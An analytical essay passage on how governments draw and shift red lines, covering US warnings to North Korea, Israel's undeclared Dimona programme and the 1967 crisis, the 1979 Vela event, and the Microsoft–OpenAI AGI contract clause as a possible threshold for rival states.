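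On 29 June 2006 Bush said that a long-range missile launch would be "unacceptable", and North Korea launched one on 4 July (Acton, 2017, *Can Trump Enforce His Red Line on North Korea?*). In early October North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear device. The American diplomat Christopher Hill replied that the United States was "not going to live with" a nuclear North Korea, but gave no hint of what Washington would do (Sanger and Yardley, 2006, *US Warns North Koreans about Nuclear Test*). North Korea carried out the test on 9 October.

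A nuclear test should be an unmistakable event, but this one was so small that at first nobody could be sure what had happened. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons, the force of 4,000 tons of TNT. Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, give a formula that relates an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude m in stable, hard rock:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

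A 4-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.9 by this formula. The US Geological Survey measured 4.2, which implies a little under half a kiloton. The estimate is rough, because an error of 0.5 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 4.6. The seismic data alone could not rule out a conventional explosion. Garwin and von Hippel calculated that 500 tons of a cheap mining explosive would fit into the last 60 metres of a tunnel three metres high and wide.

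Days after the test, American agencies were working on the assumption that it had fallen far short of success (The Washington Times, 2006). On 16 October, the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) confirmed from radioactive debris that the explosion was nuclear and put its yield at less than a kiloton. The IAEA said it still did not know, according to RFE/RL.

The doubt about whether the device had worked lasted longer. A stray neutron may have started the chain reaction before the plutonium was fully compressed. Garwin and von Hippel also thought the North Koreans might have attempted a small design, light enough for a missile, rather than a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. They argued that in either case North Korea could have little confidence in its weapons and would probably test again, as it did in 2009. A government whose limit was a usable weapon could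 have maintained in October 2006 that North Korea had not crossed it.

Washington did not need that excuse, since it had never promised to attack. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and within a week of the test Hill was again telling reporters that the United States would not live with a nuclear North Korea (Dawn's *Nuclear North Korea not acceptable, says US*, 2006). He could say the same thing before and after the test because phrases such as "not accept" and "not tolerate" express an attitude without committing anyone to act.

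### The line against transfers

On the day of the test, Bush set a new limit, saying that if North Korea transferred nuclear weapons or material to other countries or groups, the United States would consider it "a grave threat" and hold North Korea fully accountable (White House, 2006). Gross (2006), in *North Korea Rolls the Dice and Conducts Missile Tests*, read this as an explicit red line that implied a military response, but the Associated Press reported that Bush refused to tell an interviewer how he would retaliate.

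The United States would have been far more willing to fight over a bomb on its way to terrorists than over one in a North Korean bunker. But a transfer is much harder to detect than a test, because a bomb's worth of plutonium fits in a small box. Harold Smith, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Garwin and von Hippel, wrote that chemists might be able to trace the plutonium to North Korea by its mix of isotopes. They would need a sample first, which might mean waiting until someone had used the bomb.

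North Korea was already helping Syria build the disguised reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. The United States published its evidence in April 2008 but took no military action against North Korea. That October it removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, even though North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities had left out its nuclear exports. Bush could overlook the affair because his warning covered nuclear weapons and material, and help with a reactor is arguably neither. He also had a reason to overlook it, since he was trying to shut down Yongbyon by negotiation.

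### Long-range missiles in 2017

Missiles that could reach the United States became the next concern, and they were difficult to define. On 29 February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests in return for food aid. Sixteen days later it announced a satellite launch. A satellite rocket uses much the same technology as an intercontinental missile. The United States argued that the launch was a disguised missile test, and the deal collapsed.

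By the end of 2016, North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests. Its leader, Kim Jong-un, said in his 2017 New Year address that preparations for an intercontinental missile test were in their final stage. President-elect Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that North Korea claimed to be close to a nuclear weapon that could reach parts of the United States, and added, "It won't happen!"

Acton noted that Trump's words, read literally, ruled out the capability and not the test, but that Trump would have little control over how others understood them. A War on the Rocks article called Trump's red line shifting and imprecise. It found that by 2015 senior defence officials had said publicly at least four times that North Korea could already put a nuclear weapon on a missile able to hit American territory.

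North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017, another on 28 July and a larger one on 29 November that could probably reach all of the United States. It fired all three almost straight up, so they landed in the Sea of Japan, and analysts estimated their range from the height they reached. In September it tested a nuclear device that most experts estimated at well over 100 kilotons. The flights did not prove that a warhead would survive its return through the atmosphere, but Trump's statement had turned out to be false on any ordinary reading.

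Trump threatened "fire and fury", tightened sanctions and kept the option of a strike open, but did not attack. Acton had explained in January that to enforce the line militarily, the United States would have to destroy the missiles and the factories that made them. North Korea, meanwhile, could shell Seoul and hit American bases in Japan with missiles, some perhaps carrying nuclear warheads. It would then rebuild, so the United States would have to occupy it or keep bombing. Robert Johnson had made the same point about China in 1964.

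In June 2018 Trump met Kim in Singapore and claimed that the crisis was largely solved. Talks broke down the following year. In 2022 North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests and passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. That year Trump called the country a nuclear power, and Kim said he would talk if the Americans stopped demanding that he disarm. By the start of 2026 North Korea had still not carried out a seventh nuclear test, which American and South Korean officials had been expecting since 2022.

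### How each crossing moved the line

Washington's limits lagged behind its own estimates of what North Korea had done.

| Date | What the president ruled out | What North Korea may already have had or done |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Developing nuclear weapons | Plutonium for one or two bombs |
| May 2003 | Having nuclear weapons | One or two bombs, and 8,000 rods beyond inspection |
| October 2006 | Transferring weapons or material | Helped Syria to build a reactor |
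| January 2017 | A nuclear missile able to reach the United States | That capability, according to Pentagon officials |

In three of the four cases, a president who strictly enforced the limit might have had to act on the day he announced it. The exception is the limit on transfers, which North Korea could claim not to have crossed.

A government has good reasons to draw a new line after a rival crosses the old one. Perry argued in 2003 that six or seven bombs were a different kind of threat from one or two, because a country with that many could test one, sell another and still have some left to threaten its neighbours. Litwak similarly wanted a freeze in 2018, arguing that 20 warheads were better than 100. But the rival has seen its last crossing go unpunished and may expect the same next time.

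### Whether unenforced red lines damage credibility

Many politicians believe that a government weakens all its other threats when it fails to carry out one. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that red lines that constantly shift damage the credibility of those who set them. Schelling also thought that a country's reputation for action was one of the few things worth fighting over.

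Several political scientists have disputed this. Jonathan Mercer, who studied crises before the First World War in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that governments usually attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances rather than to a lack of resolve. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in the 1930s and the Cold War privately judged an opponent's threats by its military power and what it had at stake, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Khrushchev let his deadlines over Berlin pass without acting, but Western leaders continued to take his threats seriously.

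Later research has found more support for the traditional view. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), compared many international disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. This does not fully refute Press, because something else, such as military weakness, could cause a country both to back down and to attract challenges. Van Jackson argued in *Rival Reputations* (2016) that past behaviour did shape how the United States and North Korea judged each other's threats. North Korea saw American restraint early. It seized an American intelligence ship in 1968 and shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States did not retaliate with force either time.

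North Korea's conduct after 2002 is consistent with both views. It may have remembered every empty warning, but in each crisis Seoul was also within range of its artillery, which was reason enough to doubt that the United States would attack. The 1994 freeze fits Press's account better because, despite what had happened in the 1960s, North Korea accepted it while the United States was preparing to send more troops.

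The attacks on Iran in 2025 also count against the strongest claims about reputation. A government that had concluded from Korea that American threats were empty would have been wrong. But Iran was militarily weak by then and could not threaten a city the way North Korea could threaten Seoul. North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional artillery before it had a working nuclear weapon, so the main American reason for not enforcing the limits existed from the start.

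## Israel's undeclared arsenal

North Korea announced most of its nuclear advances, but Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it has about 90 warheads. Israel has also never acknowledged a test, so its neighbours never had a public event to react to. Of all the nuclear programmes, Israel's is the closest parallel to AGI as an advance without a visible threshold. Egypt's president threatened a preventive war over the programme, and the two countries went to war in 1967, just as Israeli teams were assembling their first bombs. Historians disagree about how closely the war and the programme were connected.

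### How Israel hid the Dimona reactor

In 1955 the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, asked a young defence official, Shimon Peres, to find out how Israel could make nuclear explosives. Peres wanted a foreign supplier, and in October 1957 France secretly agreed to provide a large plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and had it shipped from surplus stocks in Britain. Israel also secretly built a six-storey plant for separating plutonium beneath the site, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*.

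Cohen and Burr (2015) argue in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* that Israel hid Dimona mainly from the United States, which could have pressed France and Norway to pull out of the project. Israel also accepted a small American research reactor, partly as camouflage. When the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat in April 1958 about plans for an "experimental" reactor, American analysts assumed he meant the small one. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American official about the heavy water, but a memo about the conversation never got past the middle levels of the government.

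In the summer of 1960 an American businessman mentioned to the US embassy that the French were building a reactor in the Negev. That September the American ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli treasury official hosting them, improvised and said it was a textile plant. Photographs taken later that year plainly show a reactor dome.

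On 8 December 1960 American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the reactor at Dimona. Two weeks later Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that it was "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The reactor's existence was now common knowledge, more than six years before Israel had a bomb, and the argument shifted to its purpose.

*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes another American report, from December 1960, which stated flatly that the project was for weapons and would include a plutonium separation plant. Every later American report that Burr and Cohen know of treated the separation plant as an open question until the late 1960s. Although American scientists visited Dimona repeatedly in those years, their government seems to have become less sure of its correct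 1960 finding.

### What American visitors could establish

President Kennedy demanded twice-yearly visits to Dimona, and in 1963 Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject to Israel's security, according to the National Security Archive. The two governments ended up with roughly one visit a year. Visitors could see the reactor and hear explanations of it, but they could not search the site. Yitzhak Rabin, who became ambassador to Washington in 1968, said that Israel had deliberately avoided the word "inspect" because a visitor is a guest (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*). The arrangement covered only Dimona, not the places where Israel was making missiles.

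After the 1969 visit, the American team reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), members also blamed their own government, which they said was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

The visits may have falsely reassured US officials. In a paper for a January 1968 summit, the State Department drew on them to say that it was "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not started a weapons programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*. Israel had assembled its first devices seven months earlier. Some CIA officials had believed since 1966 that Israel had the capability, but they had not told the State Department.

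President Johnson also hoped to calm Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, by telling him that the Americans had found nothing alarming on their visits. According to a study on the Jewish Virtual Library, Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, wanted to keep Nasser guessing and agreed only under pressure in June 1964.

### Nasser's threat and the crisis of May 1967

Nasser gave Eshkol a reason to be careful. In an interview reported in JTA's *Israel's Capability to Produce Atom Bomb Raised in TV Discussion*, he said that if Egypt was sure Israel was preparing atomic weapons, "we will have to begin a preventive war". He admitted that he was not sure yet. This red line depended on what Nasser believed rather than on what Israel did, so Israel could avoid crossing it by leaving him in doubt.

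The historian Avner Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that Israel could have tested a bomb in the second half of 1966. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused to allow a test. It would have broken Israel's promises to the United States and defied the governments negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it might have provoked Egypt into all-out war.

Israeli intelligence officers did not think Nasser could carry out a preventive war, but they took seriously the possibility of an air raid on Dimona alone. Rabin, then the army's chief of staff, worried in 1965 that if Egypt bombed the reactor and Israel went to war in response, the whole world might issue Israel an ultimatum. Other governments had never accepted Dimona as legitimate, so they might have sympathised with the attacker.

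In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 17 and 26 May aircraft flew high over Dimona, and the Israeli air force could not intercept them. Cohen thinks Egypt may have been within hours of bombing the Dimona reactor on 26 or 27 May when Nasser called off the attack. Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on 5 June and won the war in six days.

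During the crisis Israeli teams fitted nearly all of their handful of nuclear cores into improvised bombs. They also chose an empty site for a demonstration explosion in case the army collapsed. As far as Cohen can tell, no political or military leader asked them to do this. The scientists found it unthinkable to do nothing. If the Israeli programme had a technical threshold, this was it, and foreign governments did not see it. Two or three months earlier the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, had dismissed intelligence reports that Israel was only weeks from a bomb.

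### How much the bomb had to do with the war

Cohen argues that understanding how gravely Israel viewed the Egyptian troops in Sinai requires knowing of its fears for Dimona. He has also claimed that Nasser went to war largely to prevent an Israeli bomb, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel's 'Nuclear Ambiguity' Under the Spotlight as 1967 War Commemorations Get Underway*. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007) that the Soviet Union started the crisis as part of a plot against the Israeli programme, and that Soviet pilots flew the planes over Dimona. Cohen calls their case circumstantial.

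Other witnesses remember the crisis differently. Rostow, a senior official in Johnson's government, told Cohen in an interview kept by the Wilson Center Digital Archive that he did not remember Egypt targeting Dimona. He thought the issue was whether the Arab mobilisation would pressure Israel into attacking.

The evidence for Israel's fears is good, because the Israeli historian Ami Gluska found them in army records. The evidence for Egypt's motives is much weaker. Even if Egypt planned to bomb Dimona, that doesn't show that the reactor caused the crisis, since any competent air force preparing for war with Israel would have put it on its list of targets. The false Soviet report and Nasser's wish to lead the Arab world are enough to explain the first moves. Israel's nuclear program most likely contributed to the war through Israeli fears of a raid on Dimona, which gave Israel one more reason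 to strike first.

### What it meant to "introduce" a weapon

Since the early 1960s Israeli leaders had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and Eshkol put this in a written agreement with the United States in March 1965. The agreement did not define "introduce". In November 1968 Rabin came to the Pentagon to buy 50 Phantom jets, and Paul Warnke, the official negotiating with him, tried to settle what the word meant.

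Warnke said that a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically possessing them. Rabin said that it had to test them and make them public, and that an untested device was not really a weapon. Warnke pointed out that the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. He later told an interviewer that Rabin's answer had made him realise Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). The two men exchanged letters in which each kept his own definition, and Israel received the jets.

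Rabin's definition was convenient for Israel, but it was also easier to apply. Outsiders can usually detect a test and cannot miss a declaration, whereas checking for possession would have required real inspections. Possession is also hard to define precisely. Joseph Sisco, a State Department official, suggested in April 1969 that Israel might keep all the parts of a bomb ready and leave out the "last wire". A country that did so could deny having a weapon but complete one the same day.

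### The understanding of 1969

In the spring of 1969, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study of how to respond to Israel's nuclear program. His instructions suggested distinguishing a situation in which the United States, but not the Arabs, knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device from one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy weapons. The instructions are in the same declassified file as *Israel's Nuclear Program* (Richardson, 1969), a memo to Nixon from the State Department's second-ranking official.

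The Pentagon wanted to use the Phantoms as leverage. Its deputy secretary, David Packard, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel", as documents published by Burr and Cohen show. The Pentagon also worried about Israel's new Jericho missile, which was too expensive to make sense with an ordinary warhead. Other countries would therefore assume it carried a nuclear one, and the effect might be the same whether or not Israel had the bombs.

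Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, set out a different approach. The United States could not control the Israeli programme and might not want to try, but it might persuade Israel to keep quiet. This mattered because, he reasoned, the international implications were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He also warned that the United States would be an accomplice, with no good defence if the arrangement became public, and that Israel could let the world know what it had through hints without breaking any promise.

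Nixon would not threaten to withhold the jets. On 26 September 1969 he met the new Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone, and no record of the conversation has surfaced. Kissinger later wrote that Nixon had told her his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and not test any. In October Rabin gave Israel's official, nearly circular definition of introduction as the "transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Kissinger recommended accepting it. In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the White House let the visits to Dimona lapse.

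Israel gained a deterrent and kept its supply of American weapons. Nixon avoided a fight with Israel's supporters in Congress and could still say he opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Kissinger had also feared that if the programme became public, the Soviet Union might give nuclear weapons to Arab states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. The silence probably suited Moscow and Cairo as well, though neither was a party to it. Without an announcement, Arab governments faced less pressure at home to get their own bomb or to start a war they expected to lose.

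American officials continued to protect the arrangement. When a congressman asked in 1975 what the State Department knew, its officials refused to endorse the CIA's judgement that Israel had made nuclear weapons. They feared that such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". Official American confirmation would have changed nothing at Dimona, but it would have given other governments a definite event to respond to, which they had so far managed without.

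### The double flash of 1979

Israel may have broken the rule against testing once. On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded the double flash of an apparent nuclear test somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, together or separately, but neither has admitted to a test.

A group of scientists working for the CIA reported in October that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). A White House panel disagreed. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors should have stayed in proportion to each other if the flash was distant, but during the second pulse they did not. The panel concluded in mid-1980 that a small meteoroid had more probably hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors (Wright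 and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*). American planes had also looked for radioactive dust and found none.

Some intelligence officials never accepted this. Navy scientists had underwater sound recordings that seemed to fit an explosion at sea. Burr and Cohen found that one senior official called the panel's report a "whitewash". President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

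Later research has made a small nuclear test look more likely than a meteoroid. Wright and De Geer calculated that most debris from a collision would have flown away from the sensors' field of view, and they attributed the mismatch to the satellite's age. In a second article, De Geer and Wright (2018) added the underwater sounds and traces of radioactive iodine-131 in Australian sheep. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so the traces must have been fresh. The physical evidence does not identify who would have carried out the test.

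Carter had little to gain from proof of an Israeli test. Israel had joined the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, so a confirmed violation would have forced him to punish a close ally a year after he had brokered peace talks between Israel and Egypt. There is no proof that this influenced the panel, but because the single reading was ambiguous, every government could carry on as before.

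### Whether the ambiguity kept the peace

The case for ambiguity rests mostly on what happened after 1969. The New York Times reported in 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. In 1986 a former Dimona technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave The Sunday Times photographs from inside the plant. No Arab government went to war over either report. Egypt and Syria did attack Israel in 1973, but to recover land they had lost in 1967. Kissinger seems to have been right that other governments would tolerate an arsenal they knew about as long as nobody made them acknowledge it. Still, Israel's silence may be only part of the reason. Israel had a strong army and probably a usable bomb by then, so a preventive attack would have been very dangerous even after a public test.

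The case against ambiguity is based on 1967, when Egypt did not know how far Israel's nuclear program had advanced and Israel did not know whether Egypt was about to bomb Dimona. This supports Kreps's argument that ambiguity leads to miscalculation, but it is harder to say which clear line would have helped. A line at testing would have given Nasser no reason to attack, since Israel had not tested, but it would also have let Israel build as many bombs as it liked. A line at possession would have required inspectors, whom Israel would not admit. If Israel had been open about its progress, Nasser might have become sure, which was his stated condition for war.

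In 1967 Egypt, at least, did not know how far Israel's nuclear program had advanced. After 1969 the American and Israeli leaders both knew about the arsenal and had something close to an agreement not to mention it. This second kind of ambiguity was much safer, but it was possible only because the two governments trusted each other and could talk in private. A government trying to guess what a rival's AI companies have built is more likely to be in Nasser's position than in Nixon's.

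Cohen believes that Eshkol had not decided to build an arsenal, and that if war had not come in 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been ready that year, Israel would have signed it and stopped short of a bomb. Once the scientists had assembled working devices, they could not imagine a prime minister giving up the devices for anything except perhaps a real peace. If Cohen is right, fear of an attack helped produce the weapon that Nasser had threatened war to prevent.

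## The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Rabin and Warnke argued over the word "introduce" because a sale of fighter jets depended on it. Microsoft and OpenAI later made contract rights depend on the term "AGI". Under their agreements from 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI had built AGI. This is the best-known attempt to give AGI a definition with legal consequences. If the companies had found a definition that worked, foreign governments might have been able to use it too.

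### A licence that stopped at AGI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AGI for everyone's benefit. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison, 2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that AGI would be the most important technological development in human history (Fortune, 2019). A nonprofit board that believed this had good reason not to give one company the rights to AGI in advance.

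OpenAI had already defined AGI in its April 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It later explained on its website that its board would decide when it had built such a system, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover that system (CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes the passage).

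The charter definition is hard to apply. Suppose AI outperforms people at 60 per cent of the tasks in an economy, but those tasks account for only 35 per cent of all wages. The two sides could disagree about whether AI outperforms people at most work, depending on whether they count tasks or wages. The definition also leaves open whether software that outperforms every accountant but cannot lay bricks would qualify, and whether it must be cheaper than the people it replaces.

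It was also unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose. Under the wording on OpenAI's website, it would have kept its licence to the older models and lost only the AGI system. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, described a more serious possible loss, in which OpenAI's board could cut off access that otherwise ran to 2030. Even losing only the AGI system would have hurt Microsoft, because it had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's technology and would have had to compete using outdated models.

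### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the two companies reached an unpublished agreement. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported the agreement's test for AGI, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The profit test seems to have supplemented the charter definition rather than replaced it, judging from The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

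The figure makes sense as a financial term because OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. The test roughly marked the point at which investors could expect to receive everything they were owed. The figure makes much less sense as a measure of intelligence. A chatbot that made a profit of $10 a year from each of a billion users would make $100 billion in ten years without improving at all. A far more capable system might never earn that much if competitors sold something similar at a low price.

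The profit test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a new model met it on the day it was finished, and Microsoft could have replied that the sales forecasts were unrealistic. A test of profits already earned would have been easier to check than "most economically valuable work", because accountants can audit profits.

The amount may not have been fixed either. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial in California in May 2026, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described planning documents from early 2023 that the court disclosed. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told its board to expect $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. According to California Insider, the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025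 until OpenAI met it. Four such increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test rose with the target, the threshold was rising by at least a fifth every year, while OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

One of The Information's sources also said that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed up to 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This conflicts with the reports that the board could cut Microsoft off. Outsiders could not settle the matter because they could not read the contract.

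### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise itself as a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's support, so the two renegotiated. Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum on 11 September. The final agreement followed on 28 October, when Microsoft (2025) published a summary of the terms. The agreement left the declaration of AGI to OpenAI but required an independent panel of experts to verify it.

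The new agreement also made less depend on the verdict. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any OpenAI built after AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Even then it would keep its rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to much of the code. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the share at roughly 20 per cent. Until AGI, only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, could offer other businesses direct access to OpenAI's models.

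Another provision let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies said only that these limits were far above what developers then used to train leading models. Like the Iran deal's limits on centrifuges, they applied to something engineers can measure.

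The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what definition of AGI it would apply. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed that they did not share a definition or a timeline. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were by then aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they said they would define what that meant rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

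The technology writer M.G. Siegler considered the old arrangement a huge conflict of interest, since OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been reached and OpenAI had money at stake in the answer. He thought the panel was a better arrangement, but doubted that experts could define AGI when the companies themselves could not.

### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon and issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their partnership had not changed. OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained "the same". The companies still did not publish the definition.

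Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay it the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause no longer applied.

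| | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided that AGI had arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to the panel | Nobody |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | To 2030, reportedly excluding AGI | To 2032, including after AGI | To 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Did not apply to AGI, according to OpenAI's website | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

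Microsoft did not say how the amendment affected its access to OpenAI's research methods, which was to end in 2030 or when AGI was verified. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters more broadly that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Microsoft therefore had no apparent contractual reason to care whether Astra was AGI.

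It is less certain whether Amazon's contract has an AGI clause. Amazon agreed in February to invest $15 billion at once and up to $35 billion later. It must pay the second sum if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone, which the companies blacked out in their public filing. Before the deal, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the milestone might be AGI. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But he ruled out only deals that end at AGI, and reaching Amazon's milestone would start a payment. An AGI trigger could still have been in force in Amazon's contract in September 2026, although no public evidence shows that it was.

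No court ever decided what the clause meant. In a 2024 lawsuit, Musk asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, but he withdrew the case. At the 2026 trial over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, the judge barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The Information reported that the subject was always present but was not discussed directly.

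### What a declaration would have revealed

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Under the terms of October 2025, if OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, Microsoft's 20 per cent share would be $6 billion, so bringing the panel's verdict forward by three months would save OpenAI $1.5 billion. OpenAI could also keep its new research methods to itself and offer direct access to its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft would lose on each count, though it would recover part of the money through the value of its stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI.

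OpenAI also had reasons to delay declaring AGI. It had just promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and a dispute with its main supplier would have been risky. Under the older terms, both companies had more to lose, and a declaration would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit.

A foreign government trying to judge whether OpenAI had AGI would have had to allow for the company's contractual incentive to declare it. Suppose the government put the chance that OpenAI had AGI at 20 per cent, and believed that a company with nothing to gain would announce AGI 90 per cent of the time if it had it and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. An announcement should then raise the estimate to 82 per cent. But if the contract's rewards raised the chance of a false announcement from 5 to 40 per cent, the same announcement should raise the estimate only to 36 per cent.

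The contract also affects what a rival should infer from silence. Without the contract, silence should lower the rival's estimate that the company has AGI from 20 per cent to about 3. If the company is so afraid of a legal battle that it would announce a real AGI only three times in ten, and a false one only once in a hundred, silence should lower the estimate only to 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a rival would have needed similar ones, and it could not have estimated them well without reading the contract.

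The panel could have rejected a false declaration, but it would not have met if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it. The April 2026 amendment removed the financial motive to declare AGI early or late, but it also removed the only outside check on a declaration.

### Whether a foreign government could have used it

The clause had some qualities of a good marker. It was famous, at least among people who follow AI. A verdict from the panel would have had a date, unlike a gradual improvement in technology, and would have come from people outside OpenAI's management. It might have been especially useful to a government that wanted to justify an attack. In 2025, Israel had to rely on secret intelligence for the most important part of its case for attacking Iran, whereas a rival of the United States could have quoted experts chosen under an American contract.

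A government needs to know what a threshold means before it threatens war over it, and only the outline of the clause's threshold was public. The profit test became known through leaked documents, and the panel's criteria were never released. The clause also applied only to OpenAI, so Google, Anthropic or a Chinese developer could have built AGI without anyone convening the panel.

Microsoft and OpenAI could also move the threshold by rewriting their clause whenever it suited them both, whereas Iran could not change what 60 per cent enrichment meant by agreeing on a new definition with a business partner. The panel was in the contract for six months. A government that had based its war plans on it would have had to start again in April 2026, without any particular change in the technology.

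The clause also did not measure what a rival would fear most. A model that could locate nuclear submarines would alarm Beijing or Moscow long before it earned $100 billion, and it might never earn that much. A model that took over most office work could meet the charter definition and still do little for an army in the short run. A country that grows much richer can eventually buy more weapons, but that connection is far too loose for a general to use in deciding when to act. By the time AI outperforms people at most work, the advance that worried the rival has already happened.

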